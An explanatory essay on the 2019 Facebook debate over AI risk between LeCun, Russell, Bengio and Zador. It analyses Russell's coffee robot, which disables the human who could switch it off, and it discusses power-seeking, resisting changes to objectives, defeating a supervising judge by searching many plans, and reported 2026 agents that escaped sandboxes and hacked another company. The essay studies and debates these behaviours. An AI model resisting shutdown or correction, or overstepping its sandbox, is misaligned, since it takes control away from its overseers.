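# Bengio's argument from uncertainty in the 2019 Facebook debate on AI risk

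## What was the 2019 debate about?

In autumn 2019, people commenting under a Facebook post debated whether an AI system could turn against humans without anyone having intended it, and how hard that would be to prevent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, joined as a mediator after others had stated the main positions. He applied the argument from uncertainty to AI. This argument holds that if nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be grave enough, then research on preventing it is justified before anyone knows how likely it is.

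### The article and the thread

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece by Yann LeCun and Tony Zador. LeCun was a professor of computer science at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook. Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. When LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, Bengio joined the discussion in the comments, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. LeCun and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep neural networks.

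Most readers know the thread through a transcript, Pace (2019), *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Ben Pace tidied the formatting, fixed some typos and posted it on 4 October (GreaterWrong, 2019). A second, partial transcript, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, dates the exchange to the end of September and includes a few of LeCun's comments that Pace's version lacks. The technology site The Next Web had covered the argument by 10 October in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019).

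In the article, LeCun and Zador base their case on the distinction between intelligence and motive. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence also helped individuals among our primate ancestors dominate others, and LeCun and Zador think this history misleads people into treating intelligence and the drive to dominate as the same thing. If we had descended from orangutans, which live mostly alone, or from elephants, whose females cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, the link might not seem so natural. In their view, AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence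 can serve whatever goals people set.

In the article, LeCun and Zador complained that fear of a robot takeover draws attention away from likelier harms. They expected that armies would almost certainly weaponise AI, and they cited a prediction that it might eventually displace 47 percent of US jobs.

The evolutionary part of the argument has a gap. Natural selection produces creatures that try to stay alive, but the fact that AI systems did not go through it does not show that nothing else could have the same effect. In the first comment in Pace's transcript, a reader named Elliot Olds raised this point with the example of a generally intelligent AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Shutting it down would interfere with that goal, so it will resist, and it will try to gain power because power helps it make money. Olds added that LeCun had often written about AI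 fears but never, to his knowledge, about this one.

Olds was describing instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead an agent to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, without anyone having to program them in. These intermediate goals are called "instrumental" because the agent pursues them as means to its final goal.

### Russell's coffee robot

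Russell answered Olds's question with an example small enough to check by hand. The example is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the action and chance together determine the next state. Each state has a numerical reward. The best policy is the rule for choosing actions that yields the highest total reward on average. That total is the agent's objective function, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize.

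Russell described a Markov decision process (MDP) in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, and that it needs no hatred, lust for power or survival instinct to do so.

He gave no figures, but suppose the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the human alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time, which is worth 0.99 on average. If it disables the human first, it always delivers the coffee, which is worth 1. Disabling the human is therefore the optimal policy. The advantage is small, but it exists whenever the chance of shutdown is above zero, and any advantage is enough to make the policy optimal.

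Now add a safeguard term, meaning a part of the objective function that penalises harmful behaviour. Here the designer subtracts a fixed amount whenever the robot disables the human:

| Penalty for disabling the human | Value of leaving the human alone | Value of disabling the human | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1 | disable |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | disable |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | leave alone |

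Any penalty above 0.01 reverses the robot's choice. LeCun could therefore accept the mathematics and still regard the problem as easy, because one small extra term makes the killer robot harmless.

The robot's gain from disabling the human is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task, so the penalty has to be larger than that product. If the chance of shutdown rises to 10%, the penalty of 0.05 no longer works, because leaving the human alone is now worth 0.90 and disabling the human 0.95. If the value of the task rises a hundredfold, so does the threshold. An enormous penalty would be enough in both cases, but it would cover only the act the designer specified, so a robot heavily penalized for disabling the human may face no penalty for locking the kitchen door.

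Russell had been working on the same calculation for some years. His slogan that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead goes back to his 2016 article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, also in *Scientific American*. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, gave a formal treatment the same year. Its robot can carry out a plan at once or announce it and wait, giving a human the chance to switch it off. If the human acts at random, like lightning, and lets the robot proceed 99% of the time, then waiting is worth 0.99 of the plan's value, so a good plan is always better carried out at once, as with the coffee robot. The paper notes that one could add a penalty for disabling the switch, but leaves this to future work.

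They did work out a different remedy, in which the robot is unsure whether its plan is good for the human, and the human switches it off only when the plan is bad. If the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −5, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.9, because the human stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The coffee robot's behaviour therefore depends on the assumption that it takes its reward as given and learns nothing from a human reaching for the switch.

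Russell's coffee robot refutes the view that a machine will protect itself only if someone programs a survival instinct into it or evolution supplies one. One counterexample is enough for that, and Russell was right that the observation is simply mathematical. But the example does not show how common such behaviour would be in machines that people actually build. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the wider argument, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power or survival would help an agent reach its goal from the claim, often made alongside it, that the agent will in fact pursue them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. The second claim follows from the first for the coffee robot because Russell gave it only one thing to value.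 Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, for agents with several goals, one must also know what the goals are and how much weight the agent gives each one.

### LeCun's objections

Bengio's first contribution to the thread was to ask LeCun what he made of Russell's point. LeCun replied with five objections:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
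2. Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms in it.
3. Only someone incompetent would build it without a way of adding new terms later, when it misbehaves in some unforeseen manner. People do this to one another through education and law.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and energy needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
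5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, will win if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

He later described these as escalating solutions, so they are best read as layers of defence, with the others there in case the safeguard terms fail. Some are stronger than others. The point about finished tasks is correct for the coffee example but not for Olds's stock trader, whose goal has no end. Adding new terms later works as long as the machine lets people do so, but a machine with a fixed objective has much the same reason to prevent a change in that objective as to prevent a shutdown, since either could keep it from getting the reward. In comments preserved by Parlons Futur, LeCun also argued that heat limits how much computing fits into a given volume, so a smarter machine must be larger, use more power and be easier to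 hit. This is a reason to doubt that any machine would be invincible, but people might still not notice the danger in time to attack it. LeCun's only evidence that the specialised machine always wins was an analogy with viruses.

LeCun relied most on the objection about safeguard terms. After listing the five objections, he complained about a Vanity Fair article in which Russell had called his view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false". He wrote that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design super-intelligent machines yet gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". A little later he compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes will lead to deaths, which he accepted as true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

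LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, and offered as proof the orangutan, an intelligent animal that does not try to dominate. This cannot be right in general in Russell's model, where the strength of the incentive to disable the human depends on the reward at stake. That incentive is 0.01 in the case above and far larger if shutdown is likely. The claim has some merit for real minds, since it suggests that considerable intelligence can exist without much appetite for power. But the orangutan is an imperfect example, because LeCun and Zador's own article mentions that males sometimes fight over access to females.

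### Is attacking people ever the best plan?

Zador agreed with most of this but questioned whether killing people is the best way for a robot to avoid being switched off. He argued that a robot that is not all-powerful would run a serious risk by killing people, because they would retaliate and might also build well-armed "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing humans. An all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to stay switched on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador concluded that the scenarios in which killing everyone is the best plan are probably close to "a set of measure 0", a mathematical term for a set of negligible size.

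Russell replied sarcastically, asking whether 2+2 was not equal to 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He said that he had given the best policy for the MDP he had defined, and that Zador had changed the MDP. He found the protector robots frightening and supposed that the National Rifle Association would approve of them. He added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid.

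Zador was right that Russell's result depends on a button that has no downside and always works. Retaliation works in the calculation much as a safeguard term does. If attacking the human carries a 5% risk that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, the attack is worth 0.95, and leaving the human alone is better. But the deterrent weakens as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation, and the debate was about a very capable machine. The force field helps Russell's argument more than Zador's. It harms nobody directly and guarantees the coffee, so the model gives it the full value of 1, yet it leaves people with a machine they cannot stop. Zador's objection makes the killing look unlikely, but it does not reduce the danger usually called loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

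### Why would anyone build such a machine?

By this stage nobody in the thread disputed that someone could build a dangerous coffee robot. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would. She wrote that it would be odd to give a machine the ability to kill people and a mission to fetch coffee without also giving it priorities that put a human life above coffee. She was asking for value alignment, which means making the objectives an AI system pursues match what people want. A mismatch is called misalignment. Rossi considered value alignment essential but conceded that it was not easy and was still a research problem.

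Richard Mallah, another commenter, gave two reasons for thinking that good sense would not be enough. There are too many caveats to write each one into an objective function, and there is strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Small experiments support the first reason. Thorstad describes a system that was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and was rewarded for how high the top of the red brick was. It learned to stand the red brick on end. Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about more advanced systems, which need not receive their goals as crude formulas. He reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do with real power and a task to finish.

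Russell replied to Rossi that people build misaligned machines "all the time". In what he called the standard model of AI, engineers assume that the objective is fixed and known, and build a machine to optimise it. His examples were social media systems that maximise clicks and photo-labelling software that minimises its total number of errors, regardless of what those errors are. Following the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he added fossil fuel companies that maximise profit. He saw no hope of specifying the right objective in advance, and thought that AI had to be done differently. LeCun thought that a competent engineer would build in safeguards. Bengio then summarised the two sides.

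## What did Bengio argue?

Bengio made his case across a handful of short comments. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he begins by saying that LeCun and Zador trusted people to build in safeguards, while Russell doubted that safeguards would be enough. As Bengio understood him, Russell feared that a gap would always remain between a machine's objectives and what people want, and that a powerful AI could exploit it, much as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. Russell had answered the proposal for defensive robots only with a joke, which Bengio took to mean that the defenders would be armed and could be misaligned too.

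Bengio thought the central question was whether people can handle misalignment. He feared that nobody could be sure of this, but he found it reasonable to think that they would manage in the future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not.

Russell's refusal to run a small risk that the others would accept is probably only part of the explanation, because he and LeCun also disagreed about how hard the problem was, and so about how likely failure was. The 99.9% figure was Bengio's guess at what would satisfy LeCun and Zador, and neither took it up in the thread. It is not evidence of how likely failure is.

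### Greedy and foolish people

Bengio then raised a worry that the others had hardly discussed. Even if engineers learn to prevent misalignment, someone may still release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. This could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bengio saw it as another alignment problem, between powerful people and everyone else, and gave examples such as companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. AI would make the problem worse by giving a single person or organisation more power. By 2026 he thought a dictatorship built on AI was probably even more likely than loss of control, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

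A formula that he published in 2023 shows how much this worry can add to the total risk. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
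- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). Bengio left readers to choose the probabilities. With invented values of 50% for A, 10% each for B and C, and 90% for D, the risk is 0.95%. If alignment research reduced C to zero, the risk would fall to 0.5%, all of it from deliberate misuse. In this example, solving alignment removes slightly less than half of the risk, which helps explain why Bengio wanted policy work as well as technical research.

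### The possibility he would not deny

LeCun replied that machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective function directly. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage. He hoped that machines could learn values instead of following hard rules, and that this would make them more reliable in unforeseen situations. He wanted to treat companies similarly, with tax penalties for those that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law.

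His main point was that AI systems could, though probably not in the near future, surpass human intelligence in ways that foil our attempts to give them harmless objectives. It seemed hard to him "to completely deny that possibility", and he thought it called for more research on value alignment and on how machines could learn moral values. He thought it might also call for public policy to make it less likely that some foolish person would build AI without proper failsafes.

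After a technical exchange with LeCun over whether one AI system could set another's objectives, Bengio granted that there were many unknown unknowns about future AI, but thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". Another commenter, Yuri Barzov, asked whether people know enough about humans to build a fault-proof, friendly superintelligence. Bengio said no, but added that nobody knew it to be infeasible either. He wrote that such machines would not exist tomorrow, and that researchers had intellectual tools that might or might not lead to solutions.

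Bengio asked for very little. He did not call for halting or even slowing AI research, and he did not predict a disaster. He told LeCun that they were both trying to say how different the issue was from the Terminator scenarios in the media.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the comments give an argument with four premises:

1. Future AI systems might surpass human intelligence in ways that defeat our attempts to give them safe objectives, and nobody can rule this out. (Bengio states this.)
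2. If it happened, the harm could be catastrophic. (He states this only in part.)
3. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent it. (He states this.)
4. Finding one will take a long time, so research that starts only once the danger is obvious may finish too late. (This is supplied.)

Conclusion: research on value alignment, and on policies to prevent the careless use of AI, is worth doing now. (He states this.)

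The first premise is weaker than a forecast. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explained the difference with the example of two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi saw a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio's 2019 argument was for Szilard's kind of caution, which is about what to do, rather than Fermi's, which is about what to believe. However, Bengio did not ask anyone to assume the worst.

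Bengio stated the second premise only in pieces. In the main passage he mentioned just "harm". He used the phrase "existential risk" when describing what Russell would not accept, and he wrote of catastrophic outcomes when discussing powerful people and companies. The third premise was hardly in dispute, since Zador replied that he too considered value alignment important and unsolved.

Someone who accepted only the first three premises could still postpone the research until the machines are closer. Bengio rejects that plan with the words "not too early" but gives no reason, although his last comment in the thread, about shrinking warning time, comes close to one. He gave a fuller reason in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he wrote that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not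 decades, to put in place. This is a good reason to start early on policy, but a less direct one for technical research, because one must also believe that researchers can make useful progress on machines that do not exist yet.

Bengio has since drawn a stronger conclusion from much the same premises. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that the precautionary principle applies when the potential harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. He compared this to geoengineering, which people hold back from because their models cannot show that it would do the climate more good than harm. This argument gives a reason not to build something, whereas in 2019 he asked only for research.

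### What a 0.1% risk would mean

A simple calculation, which is not Bengio's own, shows why a 99.9% chance of success might not be good enough. If every failure would kill all 8 billion people, a 0.1% risk of failure means 8 million expected deaths (8 billion × 0.001). Research that cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% would avert 800,000 of them. If the research cost $1 billion, that would be $1,250 per expected death averted.

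This assumes a great deal:

- Failure kills everyone, although people could also lose control of AI and survive.
- The research really cuts the risk by a tenth, for which there is no evidence, and later research would not have done the same.
- A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone is as bad as the certain loss of 8 million people.
- Future generations count for nothing, and so do any benefits of AI that the research might delay.

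The calculation also needs a probability, and Bengio's argument does not supply one. A possibility that is hard to deny completely might have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is only 8, and the same research would avert less than one expected death.

Bengio has since become wary of such figures. In an April 2026 interview, published as a transcript by 80,000 Hours, the host recalled that Bengio had put the chance of doom at 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had changed. Bengio declined to give a new number because there are no scientific data from which to calculate one. He did say he thought AI should be about 99.999% safe as it approaches superintelligence. In the calculation above, that would leave 80,000 expected deaths instead of 8 million. But his figure covers only deceptive behaviour by the AI itself, so the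 danger from greedy people would be additional.

### People's uncertainty and the machine's

In the same comment in which he said it was not too early, Bengio praised Russell's approach to building safe machines. Russell proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, whereas Bengio's argument was about people's uncertainty over whether future AI will defeat their safeguards.

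Russell explained in the thread that a machine with uncertain objectives should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone the parts of the world whose value it is unsure of. Suppose the coffee robot's shortest route crosses papers on the floor. If its objective covers only coffee, the papers are worth nothing and it drives over them. If it instead treats them as having a 10% chance of mattering, and ruining papers that matter is a loss of 5, driving over them has an expected loss of 0.5. A detour with a loss of 0.01 is better. Russell also advised against using a fixed reward to train systems that deal with people, because such systems will learn to manipulate people to get more reward.

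Bengio described the idea a little differently. He wrote about a machine that estimates the uncertain consequences of its actions and avoids those that might hurt us. A robot could know that the papers matter and still be unsure whether its wheels would tear them. A careful machine would need to allow for uncertainty about both what matters and what its actions will do.

The case for research holds even if Russell's remedy is wrong. Bengio now works mainly on a different one, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. His nonprofit LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, whose core would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own.

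### How he later remembered his views

Bengio's later accounts of his earlier views don't quite match these 2019 comments, in which he described a catastrophic risk and asked for research on it. The 2023 FAQ includes the objection that guarding against machines nobody understands yet is a waste of time, since nobody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio answered, "I used to think exactly like this", and explained that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In the 2025 talk, he said that he had known some of the safety arguments but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about his children's future after ChatGPT. He told Goldman that he started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks roughly three years before their interview, which would be around the beginning of 2023.

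Bengio's interviews from before the thread are closer to his later memories. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he said he was not concerned about an existential threat from superintelligent AI. He called it science fiction and a possible distraction from more pressing issues, though he thought it was fine for some people to study it. Asked about the biggest risks of AI in the June 2019 *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (Takahashi, 2019), he named killer drones, political advertising, concentrated power and unrest from rapid automation, but not loss of control.

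A few months later he was asking for research on that danger. Russell's book *Human Compatible* may explain much of the change. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, Bengio said that when he read the book in 2019, he began to realize that making AI do what we want was not so easy.

Bengio's 2023 essay gives the most convincing account of what he thought at the time. He wrote that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not taken in what they meant for his own career. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason. This is consistent with the thread, where he supported the research without offering to do it. "I used to think exactly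 like this" is therefore too strong a description of his position in autumn 2019, though it may be accurate for earlier years.

Bengio has also given a less flattering explanation, telling 80,000 Hours that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off, because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. Outsiders can't check this, and people who have changed their minds may judge their old reasons harshly. The belief was also a reason in its own right, because it affects the fourth premise. If the safety research takes 15 years and superhuman AI is 20 to 100 years away, researchers can wait five years and still finish in time. But if superhuman AI is 5 to 20 years away, it may arrive ten years before they finish, even if they start today.

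## How did LeCun answer, and what did Bengio and Russell reply?

Bengio claimed only that a dangerous possibility was hard to deny. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun denied the possibility in places, argued in others that the danger was unlikely, and also said that it was too early to tell.

### Could another AI set the objectives?

LeCun's direct answer was that if people can build AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its objectives, they can also build equally powerful AI to set those objectives. He compared this second system to the discriminator in a GAN. He accepted the possibility Bengio raised for the sake of argument and gave a reason to expect things to go well anyway, so he was arguing that harm is less likely without ruling it out.

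LeCun suggested that an AI could learn to judge another AI's objectives, much as one neural network learns to judge another's output in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images, such as pictures of cats, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each image it sees is a real photograph. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from fake ones and the generator better at fooling it. If the discriminator gives a fake cat a 10% chance of being real because the fur is too smooth, the next adjustment to the generator makes the fur rougher. Ideally this continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess. No programmer has to write down what a cat looks like, because the discriminator learns it and its estimate serves as the generator's objective.

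Bengio, who co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, replied that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that optimising a generator against a fixed discriminator does not work because the generator ends up producing a single kind of output. Suppose the discriminator scores three pictures 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 for realism. A generator that makes all three equally often scores 0.71 on average, while one that makes only the third scores 0.72, so the best generator makes only the third. Bengio mentioned the remedy of rewarding entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. If entropy has a weight of 0.1, the even mixture adds about 0.11 to its score and beats the single picture.

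In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator keeps learning and soon gives the repeated picture a lower score. LeCun's supervising AI could presumably keep learning too. But a discriminator can correct itself because it has real photographs to compare with, and nobody has a similar collection of correct judgments about what a superhuman machine might do.

Bengio's other example came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. If the critic predicts 10 and the action earns 12, the actor learns from the difference of 2, which makes learning less erratic than using the full 12. A mistaken critic does little damage because its error cancels out on average. If it predicts 8 instead, every action in that situation looks better by the same amount. Bengio said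 that engineers use the critic as a baseline rather than as an objective function because critics are biased.

That is true of the simplest actor-critic methods but not of all of them. Many count actual rewards for only a limited time and use the critic to estimate the rest, so the critic's errors affect what the actor learns. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method from 2015, adjusts the actor to get the highest possible score from the critic, which in effect makes the critic the actor's objective function. DDPG often works, so Bengio's description was too general. But its best-known weakness supports his wider point, because the actor tends to find actions that the critic overrates. A later method, TD3, counters this by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates. In both methods the critic also keeps learning from real rewards, which again provide a check on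 its estimates.

A judge's mistakes matter more when the system it judges is better at searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge wrongly approves one in every thousand harmful plans. A machine that tries ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting one approved. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99%. An equally powerful judge might make fewer mistakes, but its power would not ensure that its own objective was right.

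LeCun also objected to Bengio's picture of armed defensive robots. He said AI built to stop rogue AI would be like the police, not the military, and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems. This partly answers the worry about weapons, but the defensive AI would still need good objectives.

Bengio concluded from the exchange that much more research was needed on how machines could learn moral objectives. Even if LeCun's proposal would eventually work, it supports that conclusion, because someone would first have to find out how to build the judge it relies on.

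### Can people correct the objectives later?

LeCun also argued that nobody has to get an objective right the first time. People have been fixing misaligned values through education and law for millennia, he wrote, and laws even restrain corporations and governments, which he counted as superhuman entities. He expected mistakes with AI, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but thought people needed a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared.

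LeCun gave Facebook, where he worked, as an example of correcting bad objectives. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. LeCun accepted that people will choose bad objectives but predicted that they will notice and fix them, so this is also an argument that catastrophe is less likely.

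Russell thought the example supported his argument. He wrote that Facebook had dropped those objectives because they were wrong, and that it had put them into a platform that was not very smart but was very powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would put wrong objectives into a super-powerful machine. Russell added that the platform was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation built to maximise profit, and that "we cannot switch it off" as a result.

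LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable. He proposed as common ground that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He also wanted an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through interaction, much as parents educate children. He suggested that they really disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

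Facebook's experience supports Russell on one point and LeCun on another. Capable engineers at a rich company deployed an objective that they later had to replace, so good sense at the design stage is not a reliable safeguard. But they did replace it, and the ranking software did nothing to stop them. That is only mildly reassuring about more capable systems, because the software could not recognise a change of objective as a threat or prevent one. The obstacle Russell described was a company's interest in profit, which is a problem of human institutions, as LeCun had been saying.

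Correction also requires someone to notice the harm. Russell compared the problem to what economists call externalities, meaning damage to things the objective leaves out. Pollution is fairly easy to measure, so governments can tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. If a system manipulates what people want or believe, the damage is much harder to measure and tax.

One of LeCun's claims went beyond probability. He wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", which, if true, would rule out the kind of accident Bengio described.

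Russell replied with the example of climate change, which many people regard as an existential or nearly existential threat, though nobody designed it to be one. He argued that people created the corporation, which maximises a fixed objective, and that fossil fuel corporations became so powerful that they "outwitted the rest of the human race". He said they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had won in the real world despite losing the academic argument. He had just attended a meeting where the consensus was that technology for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth was too dangerous to develop, because these companies would use its existence as a reason to keep burning carbon.

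The example shows that an organisation pursuing an ordinary goal can cause very serious harm. It does not quite refute LeCun, who was talking about threats to humanity's existence, and whether climate change is one is disputed. Corporations are also made up of people, some of whom understood the damage, so it was hardly an accident in the way that harm from a misaligned machine might be. One of LeCun's own comments is a bigger problem for his position. Earlier in the thread he had written that attempts to fix the values of corporations and governments occasionally fail, and that this was a more immediate existential threat than AI. Presumably nobody designs those failures. He could answer that a failed government threatens humanity only through things people designed to kill, such as nuclear weapons, but an AI with a bad objective might also use weapons that others had built.

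### Less time to react

Bengio answered the argument about correction in the last comment of the transcript. He agreed with LeCun's account of how societies update their rules but was concerned that some agents were gradually becoming more powerful. At the time these were mostly large companies and some governments, and they might later include AI systems. He wrote that when the agents were just weak humans, mistakes did limited, local harm. Smarter agents can exploit a badly written rule more easily, and more powerful ones do more damage when they exploit it, possibly to the whole of society, with little time or warning to react.

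The more powerful a misaligned system is, the less time people may have to correct it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a society can absorb 100 units of harm before the damage becomes irreversible. A system that does one unit of harm a month leaves 100 months to notice and correct it. A system ten times as powerful, doing ten units a month, leaves ten months. A law that takes two years to pass would come in time to correct the first system but not the second. Changing a line of code is much faster than passing a law, as LeCun would point out, but someone must first see the harm and have the authority to act.

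Bengio's argument is the best reply in the thread to LeCun's optimism that society can correct its mistakes, because LeCun's examples of success are cases in which society survived the mistake and could learn from it. The argument is weaker if AI's power grows gradually, since smaller failures should then come before the catastrophic ones, and people could learn from those. Whether they would learn enough depends on how quickly that power grows and on whether the early failures resemble the later ones.

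The transcript records no answer from LeCun. After reading it, David Manheim linked in the thread to a paper in which he had tried to formalise Bengio's last argument. He did not think his case was airtight, but he thought it gave a stronger reason to believe that interaction between optimising systems is fundamentally hard to manage. The paper extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines start optimising it, from single systems to groups of them. It uses poker-playing AI as an example. The failures it describes include accidental steering, in which systems push events in an unforeseen direction, and input spoofing, in which one system feeds another false information. Manheim argued that such failures are in some senses unavoidable.

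His paper supports Bengio's remark that smarter agents can exploit misalignment more easily. It is less relevant to how much warning people would get. It may be a better objection to LeCun's first proposal, since spoofing could happen when AIs interact, as they would if one set another's objectives.

### "The sex of angels"

LeCun thought the discussion was premature. He wrote that until there was at least a hint of a design for autonomous AI with non-trivial intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a French expression for a learned debate about something nobody can know. He was arguing that people could not yet say anything useful about dangerous AI, which could be true even if such AI was possible or likely.

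Russell called this a very weak argument. The concern about instrumental goals applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and he thought this covered nearly all the AI of the day. One can therefore ask what happens if engineers keep the same general plan and make the systems better at achieving their objectives. Seeing the problem doesn't require knowing how a future system will work. The coffee robot, for example, disables the human whatever motor or software it has.

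LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, but the system did not use that objective when it later did its job, so it could not spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. Machines that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective existed in games and simple simulations, he said, but they learned too inefficiently to be practical in the real world.

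LeCun had found a real gap in Russell's argument, because optimising a program during training is different from the program itself optimising for something when it acts. Photo-labelling software may be trained by minimising errors, but the finished program does not plan how to reduce its errors, and it would gain nothing by disabling its owner. Russell's result applies only to machines that choose actions for their consequences. However, Russell was right that one can study such machines before they exist, as he had done with the coffee robot. LeCun's reply is a reason to think the danger was distant in 2019, but how well it still holds depends on what engineers have built since.

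### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and founded AMI Labs. He has become more dismissive of the danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In 2019 he had merely disagreed that the risk of accidentally building such a threat was high.

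The interview, published on 1 October, followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) did harmful things without human direction, including hacking another company. LeCun had "zero concerns" about these incidents as well. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and bad design. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but he said the sandboxes were leaky. He thought many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

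LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but it is close to what Russell had been warning about. Russell's coffee robot also does what its designer asked, and it is dangerous because the designer asked for the wrong thing. If LeCun is right about the incidents, they also answer his 2019 question about why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes, since some of the world's leading AI companies fitted brakes that did not work. Better engineering might have prevented every incident, and none of them shows that an AI could escape human control for good.

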